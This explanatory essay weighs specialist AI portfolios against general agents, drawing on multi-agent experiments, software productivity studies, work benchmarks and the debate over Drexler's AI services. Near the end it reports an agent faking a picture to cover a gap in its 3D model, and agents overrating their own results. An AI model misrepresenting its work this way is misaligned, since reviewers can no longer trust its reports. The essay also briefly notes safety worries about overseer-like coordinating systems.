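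However, Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools scored 19.8 percent on HLE and 46.0 percent on τ²-Bench. With either set of models, Orchestrator-8B scored only two to three points higher on these two benchmarks than the leading general model it could call. On FRAMES, where much of the work is looking up facts, its score fell only 2.5 points after the swap and was ten points higher than Claude's. The system seems to depend heavily on its best general model for hard reasoning and customer service, but much less for research it can do with a search engine.

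In an experiment close to a removal test, *Maestro* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator without the usual reward for correctly formatted requests. The orchestrator often failed to write valid requests to other models, so it mostly answered questions by itself. Its accuracy fell much further than that of a version that could still call other models but chose them less well.

A proper test would give a trained orchestrator many specialist systems and no general models to call, then compare it with the full system on routine and unfamiliar jobs. None of these projects reports such a test. Even in that test, the orchestrator itself would be a general model, because Orchestrator-8B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B and has to understand whatever the user asks. To find out whether specialists can work without any general model, engineers would have to replace the orchestrator with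 a router or a fixed workflow and give the system a job that nobody had planned for.

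## Google's experiment on the cost of dividing work among agents

Any portfolio has to divide large jobs among several systems, and dividing a job has drawbacks even if each system is good at its own part. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT tried to measure these drawbacks. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to four kinds of team. Every design had the same tools and task instructions, and the researchers tried to keep computation equal, so that differences in the results would come from how the work was organized.

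The current version of the study, revised in 2026, covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one model, one design and one benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer frontier models. All were general models, and in the main experiment the agents on a team differed only in their instructions. The results therefore show what a team gains or loses by dividing work among agents without specialist training.

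### One agent and four kinds of team

A single agent does the whole task, using tools one step at a time. Everything it has read and done stays in its *context*, the text it can draw on at every step, unless that text grows too long.

In an *independent* team, three agents each attempt the task and never communicate. A final step puts their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.

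In a *centralized* team, an orchestrator splits the task among three workers and checks their results before deciding what to do next, for up to five rounds. The workers communicate only with the orchestrator.

A *decentralized* team has no orchestrator. Three agents work on the task, read each other's findings, and debate for three rounds to reach a shared answer. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but the workers can also send some messages directly to each other.

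### Results on six kinds of work

The last two columns of the table give the change relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
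| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Operating a computer with typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

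Centralized teams raised the success rate on financial questions from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, while independent teams lowered it on Minecraft tasks from 56.8 to 17.0 percent. Averaged over all the benchmarks and designs, teams did about as well as single agents (0.3 percent worse). SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks each, so their small changes could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments have found little benefit from teams. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a simulated Mars rover controlled either by one model or by a team with separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. According to that study, the single model was faster, used fewer tokens and was correct slightly more often, though the difference in accuracy could have been due to chance. *CooperBench* (2026)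 describes a "curse of coordination" in which AI agents did much worse working together than one agent did with the same total work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

### A crafting task and a financial question

In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an object from the materials in its inventory. A single agent made a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, in three turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and responding. It looked up the recipe, which calls for six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern, moved the blocks to the crafting grid, and crafted the wall.

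A centralized team divided this sort of task among three workers. The first researched the recipe, which takes only a moment to look up. The second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting, which Kim and colleagues consider the only necessary step of the three. The orchestrator still had to brief all three workers and read their reports.

The Decoder explains that longer recipes cause a further problem, because each action changes the inventory that later actions depend on. If one worker turns the last planks into sticks, another worker's plan to build a chest from them fails.

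The financial example involves news of a merger. A single agent searched the web and found only superficial results. It then searched company filings in little depth, and spent its third to seventh turns looking at one thing after another without covering enough. In the centralized team, one worker analyzed regulation and news, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. They could work at the same time because none needed the others' results, and the orchestrator combined what they found.

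Whether a task can be split into separate parts therefore matters more than how complex it is. The researchers gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, based partly on how much its steps depend on each other, and suggested that teams help when the score is below about 0.40. But Finance Agent, which scored 0.41, had the largest gains from teams, while PlanCraft, which scored 0.42, had the largest losses.

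### What messages leave out

A single agent has the whole history of a job in its context, whereas agents in a team have to compress that history into messages and guess what the reader will need. Suppose an agent planning a hotel wedding reads in an email that the bride's grandmother uses a wheelchair. If the same agent later chooses the room, it can still see the email. In a team, the agent that reads the emails might report only that there will be 120 guests and a vegetarian menu, and the agent that chooses the room might pick one that can only be reached by stairs.

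Messages also take time to write and read. Kim and colleagues measure this as *overhead*, the extra turns that a team takes as a percentage of the turns that one agent takes:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns × 100

For a centralized team, this is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 × 100, or 285 percent. The researchers report that each system used an average of about 4,800 tokens per task, or roughly 3,600 English words. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The last column shows those tokens divided by the number of turns.

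| Design | Turns per task | Overhead | Success rate | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 667 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 421 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 184 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 173 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 108 |

A hybrid team thus had about a sixth as many tokens per turn as a single agent. This did little harm on financial questions, because each worker had a small, separate problem. But on Minecraft tasks, tracking materials and rules used most of the token budget before the agents had exchanged anything.

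The token figures are inconsistent, however. The paper also describes the overhead as extra tokens. It reports 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralized teams. Those two designs succeeded about equally often, so if they used the same number of tokens, their success per token would also be about equal. The overhead percentages match the numbers of turns exactly, so it is safer to treat them as extra turns than as extra tokens.

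A company might also give a team more tokens than a single agent gets. This might remove some of the losses on sequential work, but it would cost more. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that agents consume 15 times more tokens, but they don't say what the comparison is with.

Messages did have some benefits. Agents failed to use already established information in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases at baseline, but in only 8.3 percent with a centralized team. An orchestrator that collects everyone's results can evidently notice things a single agent would overlook, even though each worker sees less of the job.

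### How errors spread through a team

The researchers estimated *error amplification*, which they define as the extra work that results from failures between agents, by analyzing the tokens in records of each run. With a single agent counting as 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized ones, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralized ones. They explain the difference by saying that an orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer, whereas independent teams have no such check.

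Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 percent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17.2 times. Centralized teams failed at almost the same rate as single agents. It is hard to know what the factor of 17.2 measures, because the paper records no coordination failures in independent teams, which never try to coordinate.

The ordinary failure rates support a weaker version of the claim. Dividing work without checking it made results worse on four of the six benchmarks, and having an orchestrator check the work removed most of the damage on three of those four. Even small differences in reliability matter when many tasks depend on each other, because errors compound from one task to the next.

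### The 45 percent threshold

If one agent already does a task well, a team has less room to improve on it and still has the overhead of coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping when a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time.

They derived this figure from an equation that predicts success from the properties of the model, the task and the team. The part they used is:

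effect of adding agents = A × (0.040 − 0.236 × P)

A is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale. P is a single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from its average, so P is 0 for a task of average difficulty. More agents help when the part in brackets is positive, which is when P is below 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17. The researchers convert this to a success rate of about 45 percent.

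On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly separated cases where a team did better than a single agent from cases where it did worse for 94 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70 percent of the software bugs alone but at most 55 percent in a team, while GPT-5 nano fixed 5 percent alone and up to 35 percent in a team.

The threshold worked less well on other tasks. Working alone, OpenAI's models answered 46.5 percent of the financial questions, just above the threshold, but centralized teams of the same models answered 79 percent. Single agents completed 62.9 percent of the office tasks, and decentralized teams did slightly better.

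The exact figure is also very uncertain. The 0.040 in the equation has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true value could be zero or negative, and the threshold would change with it. The researchers call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but the result that passed their strictest checks is that teams also tend to do well on tasks that single agents do well. The evidence that adding agents helps less on easier tasks falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for results from the same benchmark being related.

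The results suggest that teams add less when a single agent already performs well, at least on work that is hard to divide. They don't justify treating 45 percent as a general threshold.

### Predicting which design will work

Kim and colleagues hoped that the equation would let engineers choose a design before building anything. They tested it by cross-validation, fitting it to some configurations and predicting the scores of the others. They measured its accuracy by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average.

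The equation's R² was 0.373, so it left most of the variation unexplained. A simpler version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360. Together, the measures of overhead, messages and errors therefore added very little to the predictions.

The equation was better at ranking the designs than at predicting scores. It identified the best design for 87 percent of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20 percent for random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the equation predicted scores poorly when a whole benchmark was left out.

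The researchers also tested their prediction method on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using the web research benchmark. For each model, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best. The best teams were centralized or decentralized, and they scored 48 to 50 percent.

Single agents based on these newer models scored 45, 36 and 34 percent, and the best team improved on them by 7 to 41 percent. Teams were therefore still useful with better models, at least on this benchmark. An engineer would still have to test several designs on the actual job, which adds to the cost of integrating a portfolio.

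### Adding more agents

Bigger teams could in principle finish more work, but they also have more agents to keep informed. In Kim and colleagues' data, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, 22 times as many as for one agent, though this is an extrapolation because most of the teams were much smaller. When the researchers tested teams of up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer in decentralized teams.

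Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The agents had roles such as product manager, system architect and engineer. The paper's title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software engineering, in which he warned that adding programmers to a project can slow it down.

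The number of tokens per agent fell at first and was usually lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew. For example, if one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents use 400,000 between them, the team uses half as many tokens per agent but four times as many in total. The low number per agent therefore doesn't show that eight is the best team size. The researchers did not report the quality of the applications at each team size, so it is unclear whether the extra agents achieved anything.

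A second experiment compared a team of agents led by a coordinator with two existing systems on five applications. The team completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, which also uses several roles. But the team used four times as many tokens, so better organization may not explain the higher score.

The comparison with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, is more useful because the two used similar numbers of tokens. The team completed 85.7 percent of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0 percent, but the team took about a third longer. With only five applications, that is close to a tie. One of the token counts must be wrong, since it would mean both systems wrote more than 850 lines of code with 1,174 tokens.

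### A team of critics

The strongest case for teams comes from a company that uses extra agents mainly to check work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes its system for financial analysis, which has more than 50 specialized roles. A planner states in advance what a good result must contain, and the user approves the plan. Other agents write and run the code, then critics check the results against the plan. A critic can reject the work and make the team try again. The critics run on models from different companies than the agents that write the code, in the hope that the two groups will make different mistakes.

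In 130 of the 522 customer sessions studied, the critics accepted the first attempt. The team fixed another 351 after a critic objected, and users rejected the remaining 41, which gives a success rate of 92.1 percent. In the sessions that needed corrections, retries used 38.6 percent of the credits customers paid for.

A session counted as a success if the user didn't reject the result, so the figure includes any errors that users missed. The researchers also couldn't measure how often critics rejected work that was already correct, so some of the 351 rescued sessions may not have needed rescuing.

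Google's experiment directly compared the team with a single agent on only one task, which was to match nine invoices against a company's expense records and find a $40 discrepancy. The single agent found it in 6 of 10 attempts and was equally confident every time. The team found it in 18 of 20, but took about four minutes instead of one or two. Asking the single agent to check its own work didn't help. In three of five trials where it had started with the correct answer, it changed to a wrong one.

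This is weak evidence that teams are better in general. It covers one task and few attempts, the single agent had less computation, and all the researchers worked for Isotopes AI, the company that built the system. If both systems were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the team's favor would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

The result also fits the Google experiment, where centralized teams did best on financial questions too. Checking an invoice is easier to separate from the rest of a job than planning a sequence of actions is. The critic needs the invoice, the result and a list of requirements, but can do without most of the writer's earlier steps.

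### What specialist training would have to make up for

These drawbacks probably apply to portfolios of specialist systems as well, but the Google experiment can't show whether specialists would perform well enough to outweigh them. The improvement needed varies widely by task. On PlanCraft, the best team succeeded 34.6 percent of the time and a single agent 56.8 percent, so specialists would need to raise the team's success rate by 64 percent to match the single agent. On SWE-bench Verified, they would need to raise it by only about 2 percent. On financial questions, dividing the work improved results without any specialist training.

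Kim and colleagues came closest to testing a mixed portfolio when they combined strong and weak models in 13 teams for web research. The centralized mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. The decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

Within each company's range of models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. In the AORCHESTRA experiments, however, replacing a strong orchestrator with a small model lowered the score by 23 points. A centralized team seems to need capable models in both roles when the work is hard to specify in advance.

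A weak general model doesn't represent a specialist well, though, because it is worse at nearly everything. AlphaFold is useful only for a narrow set of tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape, but chatbots couldn't replace it there, however well they coordinated. For tasks like that, dividing the work is worthwhile even if the overhead is large.

The loss from dividing work also depends on the information the systems have to exchange. The agents in the Google experiment exchanged messages in ordinary language, which can omit almost any detail. A booking system that sends a date and a room number to a key system through a fixed workflow can omit much less. Portfolios should therefore lose least on routine jobs where engineers know in advance what each system needs, and most on jobs like the wedding, where a detail in an early email can matter weeks later.

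## Software firms and the work between automated tasks

Agents can lose details when they pass messages, and a business also has to check results, deal with surprises and decide who answers for mistakes. Software development is a good place to see how much of this work remains after AI takes over individual tasks, because AI already writes much of the code and developers' tools record most of the steps between a line of code and a finished product.

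### From lines of code to released products

Developers save their work as *commits*, which are small sets of related changes. When a change is ready, they open a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the project's shared code, so that colleagues can review it first. Later they package the code as a *release* for people to install.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code while a person types, interactive agents write code alongside the person, and autonomous agents work on an assignment alone. The economists compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The two had been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks.

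| Measure | With all three kinds of tool (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The economists also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

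Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have done so just as they were about to write a lot of code. The economists found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption. They couldn't measure software quality directly, and their data largely exclude programs that companies build for their own use.

### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's internal records to study 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

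By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The pull requests had also become larger, so developers hadn't reached the target by splitting the same work into smaller ones.

Some of the increase may have had other causes. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46 percent. Two other methods gave average increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

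The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while an AI tool reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. People commented on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent, and approved about half of all pull requests without comment throughout the period.

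The share of pull requests that revert, or undo, an earlier change stayed stable, so quality didn't collapse, though this measure doesn't capture bugs that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to change later. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although they note in a footnote that it fell from 91 to 85 percent. If those rates apply to the start and end of the period, the average developer's unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to nearly seven.

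This company was an unusually favorable case because it set no limit on spending for AI tools. Its monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

### What else could explain the gap

Neither study measured how much time developers spent fitting pieces together, so integration work may not explain the whole gap between commits and releases.

Demirer and colleagues favor a weak-link explanation for the shrinking gains, in which people still have to review code and launch products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. At that value, if writing code made up half the cost of a product, unlimited free code would raise output by only about 26 percent with other inputs unchanged. But they obtained the 0.25 by fitting their model to the same shrinking gains, so it isn't independent evidence that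 human work caused them to shrink.

Some of that human work, such as deciding what is worth building, would remain even if every program connected perfectly. The measures may also exaggerate the gap. AI can write long-winded code, which inflates the line count, and a release today may contain more features than one did in 2022. Developers may be using AI for side projects that they never meant to release.

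To explain app usage, Demirer and colleagues suggest that the additional apps may be poor or that users may need time to find them. They say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. People also have limited time to use apps.

The review backlog at He and colleagues' company is better evidence of the work integration takes, because reviewers check, among other things, whether a change fits the rest of the product. AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to merge after first human review than others of similar size by the same author, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code did need 11.8 percent more rounds.

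### Connections and the Model Context Protocol

Integration work has four parts: connections, shared context, exceptions and responsibility. Connections are the easiest to count. Linking each of 50 systems directly to every other takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 custom links, while connecting them all to one hub takes 50. Adding a 51st system takes 50 new links in the first design and one in the second.

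The 1,225 links are a worst case, since a hotel's pricing program doesn't need to exchange data with its door locks. The hub requires all 50 systems to share a format that can express whatever any of them must pass on, and if the hub breaks, none of them can communicate with each other.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, makes this kind of connection easier to build. It standardizes how AI applications find and use outside tools and data. A hotel, for example, puts a small program called a server in front of its booking system. The server lists the available tools, with a name, a description in ordinary language and the required inputs for each. Any AI application that supports MCP can read the list, send a request in the standard format and receive the result, so the hotel doesn't need a new connector for every AI product it tries.

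MCP doesn't specify what the data mean. If the booking system lists room 12 as "available", the room might be clean and ready, or merely unsold. Somebody also has to decide which tools to use and in what order, what happens when two systems give conflicting data, and who may approve a refund.

MCP's tool descriptions are mainly useful to a language model, which can read them and choose a tool. In a fixed workflow, a programmer has to read them and choose in advance. MCP is therefore most convenient when a general model chooses the tools, although specialist systems can do the work behind each server.

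### Context, exceptions and responsibility

Shared context is what a system needs to know about the rest of the job. In a study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022 and by about 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Older code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. That missing context could explain the difference, but so could the more modern technology used in the newer collections.

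Context also affects how firms divide work among people. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that AI could change which tasks belong to which job by reducing the loss of context, without automating anything. In his model, most technological change shifts the boundaries between jobs gradually, but standardized interfaces can reorganize work abruptly. If that is right, a standard like MCP could affect how firms organize work more than its modest technical role suggests.

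Exceptions are cases that the designers didn't plan for. A guest might book two rooms, cancel one, and ask to move the deposit to her sister's stay in May. A receptionist can sort this out in a minute. The booking, billing and refund systems may each handle their part correctly and still charge the sister twice. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of systems, so engineers can't test them all.

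A developer who approves a pull request checks it for mistakes and also accepts some responsibility for the result. Software could route the approvals, but it couldn't take on that responsibility. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but the researchers warn that companies need to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

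### Twenty steps in a row

Errors compound quickly across the steps of a job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. If each step is 99 percent reliable, the whole job succeeds 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). If each step is 95 percent reliable, it succeeds only 36 percent of the time.

Checking and repair can greatly raise the success rate of the whole job. Suppose each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, a checker catches 90 percent of failures, and the system retries each caught failure once with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 99.3 percent of the time, and the whole job succeeds 86 percent of the time. A checker that catches only half the failures raises the whole job's success rate to 59 percent.

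Checks cost money, so it matters where a company puts them. It could check every step and repeat any that fail, or check only the finished job and start again if anything is wrong. The table gives the average cost of a correct result when each step costs $1 and checks are perfect.

| Reliability of each step | Cost of a check | Check every step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $1 | $42 | $59 |
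| 95% | $5 | $126 | $70 |
| 99% | $1 | $40 | $26 |
| 99% | $5 | $121 | $31 |

Frequent checks make sense when steps are unreliable and checking takes little effort. As reliability improves, it takes less effort overall to let the system work through many steps before anyone checks the work.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* develops this idea with the example of a data scientist. AI fetches the data, analyzes them and drafts a report, and she checks only the report. If she did the analysis herself, the AI's work would be split in two, and she would also have to check the data it fetched. Giving the analysis to AI may therefore be cheaper even if she is better at it. In data on AI use, people are more likely to give AI a step when it also does the neighboring steps, which fits this pattern.

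This is a problem when a set of specialist systems doesn't cover every step. If the systems can do steps 1 to 9 and 11 to 20, a person has to do step 10 and may have to check the earlier steps, so the missing step can take more time than its share of the work would suggest.

### When the quality of each task multiplies

A step can also succeed but produce mediocre work that makes the rest of the product less valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model production by multiplying the qualities of all the tasks together. If a product needs 50 tasks and each reaches 99 percent of the ideal quality, the product reaches only 61 percent.

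The worker in their model has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others. Suppose she has 12 hours for three tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it. She spends four hours on each, which gives an output of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Now a machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 2, half as well as she did. If it does one task, she can spend six hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 2 × 6 × 6 = 72. Even an inferior machine helps, because it frees her time. But if it does two tasks, output falls to 2 × 2 × 12 = 48, because the time freed by the first machine had already made her better at the second task. In this example, a second machine is worthwhile only if its quality is above 3.

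The value of automating one task thus depends on what happens to the rest. Gans and Goldfarb also show that a firm may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks they keep become more valuable. They conclude that counting the tasks in a worker's job that AI can do exaggerates how many workers it replaces.

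At the company He and colleagues studied, managers had asked for more pull requests, and people commented on a smaller share of them. Developers could have spent the time they saved by writing code faster on reviewing it more carefully, but they didn't. In the model, a firm can gain by moving people's attention to the remaining tasks, but a firm that rewards only volume may not get that benefit.

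### Separate tasks and whole projects

If finished tasks are hard to combine into a product, AI should score higher on tests of single tasks than on tests of whole projects. Two benchmarks from October 2025 allow a rough comparison.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested models on separate tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The researchers found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work.

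*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

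By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The next best model, Opus 4.8, reached 8.3 percent. The testers had also given the agents better software and larger budgets, so the models alone may not account for the whole increase.

The gap between the two benchmarks is an imprecise measure of how hard it is to integrate tasks, because many freelance projects involve 3D models, video or specialized design software, which AI still can't use well. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports why the early agents failed, and some projects had more than one fault. Poor quality was the most common, at 45.6 percent, while 35.7 percent were incomplete and 14.8 percent were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Poor quality means that the pieces themselves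 were bad, whereas incomplete and inconsistent work looks more like a failure to join them.

The chain arithmetic also fits these results badly. If each extra hour of work added chances to fail, long projects should have had lower success rates than short ones. The Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall with the time a project had taken a person. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes. The time a person needs is a poor measure of the number of steps an AI needs, and failures aren't independent, since an agent that can't read music will fail at every bar.

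Newer models do better on another test of long professional jobs. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks with verifiable outcomes. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 percent of them but had an overall score of 77.4 percent. The difference suggests that the overall score gives credit for partly finished work. If so, the model often did most of a job without finishing it. The pass rates aren't comparable with those for the freelance projects because the tasks are different.

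These benchmarks also leave out some of the work between tasks. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, so no agent has to ask what the client meant or adapt when the client changes their mind halfway through.

### Would one general agent avoid these costs?

A general agent that did the whole job could avoid some of the handoffs between systems. Google's experiment suggests this would help most when each step depends heavily on the ones before it. A general agent could also handle many exceptions that no specialist system covers.

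A single general agent would still need access to the hotel's bookings, accounts and door locks, so engineers would have to build most of the same connections to the hub. It could also lose track of its own work. The agents that changed a house's design between views were mostly single general agents, so messages between specialists can't have caused all the inconsistencies.

Someone would also have to check a general agent's work and take responsibility for it. The coding tools in both software studies relied largely on general models, so the review backlog built up even without many specialized systems. More capable models may need less checking, but human reviewers will remain a bottleneck as long as companies want a person to approve each important change.

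AI reviewers could relieve that bottleneck if they were reliable. The Center for AI Safety found that a separate AI critic improved agents' work, because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own results. But when the center used an AI judge to score finished projects, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't show. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, which current AI agents do poorly.

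Specialist systems can be easier to test if their output is simple. A hotel can test a pricing program against last year's bookings and measure how often it would have left rooms empty. A general manager's plan for the whole business is harder to test, whether the manager is a person or a machine. But specialists that pass their own tests may not work together, so the hotel would still have to test the combination.

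## Automated engineering design and whether the orchestrator becomes a general agent

Testing how a set of specialist systems works together, and deciding what to change when it doesn't, is a separate job. In a large project, whoever does that job directs all the others. If software takes it over, that software may be the general agent that the specialist systems were supposed to make unnecessary.

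Drexler addresses this worry in section 26 of his report, using engineering design as his example. It is a hard case for his view because a useful design system has to model the outside world, make plans and talk with people. AI safety researchers had warned that a question-answering system with those abilities could be dangerous, for example by using people as unwitting tools.

### Designing a ferry

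Drexler outlines a layered design system. One layer turns people's words, drawings and gestures into an informal description. The next turns that description into a technical specification and lets people refine their objectives. The core repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. A library stores good designs for reuse, and experience with finished products informs later designs. Drexler points out that human engineers organize design in the same general way.

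Suppose an island town asks such a system for an electric ferry that carries 40 cars to the mainland in 20 minutes. Specialist systems could shape the hull, size the battery, check the steel structure and simulate an evacuation. The table shows what different kinds of connecting software could add.

| Step | Fixed workflow | Router | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | Asks a standard list of questions | Sends the request to the ferry software | Asks why the crossing must take 20 minutes |
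| Proposing designs | Varies a standard hull within set limits | Picks a hull program for this size of ship | Suggests two smaller boats instead |
| Evaluating designs | Runs the same tests on every design | Picks a simulator for each design | Notices that no test covers ice in the harbor |
| Assigning work | Follows a set order | Matches each task to a service | Decides what the tasks are |
| Monitoring | Raises an alarm when a number passes a limit | Sends the alarm to the right service | Works out whether two delays have the same cause |
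| Revising | Repeats set steps until the results settle | Sends a rejected design to another service | Changes the plan, or asks the town to change its goal |

A fixed workflow can do a lot of this, including some of the revising, which a programmer can write in advance as a loop. Suppose the ferry weighs 400 tonnes without its battery, and the battery must be a tenth of the total weight. A 40-tonne battery brings the total to 440 tonnes, which requires a 44-tonne battery, and so on until the total settles at about 444 tonnes.

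Suppose a ferry of that weight sits too deep in the water for the town's harbor. The town could dredge the harbor, carry fewer cars or accept a slower crossing. As a rough rule, the energy a ship needs to cover a given distance rises with the square of its speed, so a crossing of 25 minutes instead of 20 would use about 36 percent less energy and the battery could be smaller. The hull and battery programs can't choose the slower crossing, because the town specified 20 minutes. Drexler's second layer would let the town change its requirements, but a component or a person would first have to identify the shallow harbor as a reason to ask the town about them.

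None of the parts that Drexler lists in section 26 assigns work. Elsewhere he says that a complete collection of services would include one that coordinates the others and gives people a single way to use them all. He also notes that building a system from very different subsystems takes different methods from designing computer chips or aircraft, so the chief engineer's job might be one more specialty.

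That is plausible for ferries. A program trained on thousands of ferry projects could learn that a shallow harbor often means a slower crossing. But a vaccine factory would need a different director, and so would every other kind of project. Some component would then have to choose the director, or create one for a new kind of project.

### Ngo's argument about the overseer

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo calls the component that combines the services an overseer. He argues that even if each service is limited and effective, combining them for unfamiliar tasks would require a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. He thinks it would probably also require training with very long episodes, so that the overseer could carry out complex plans and monitor them.

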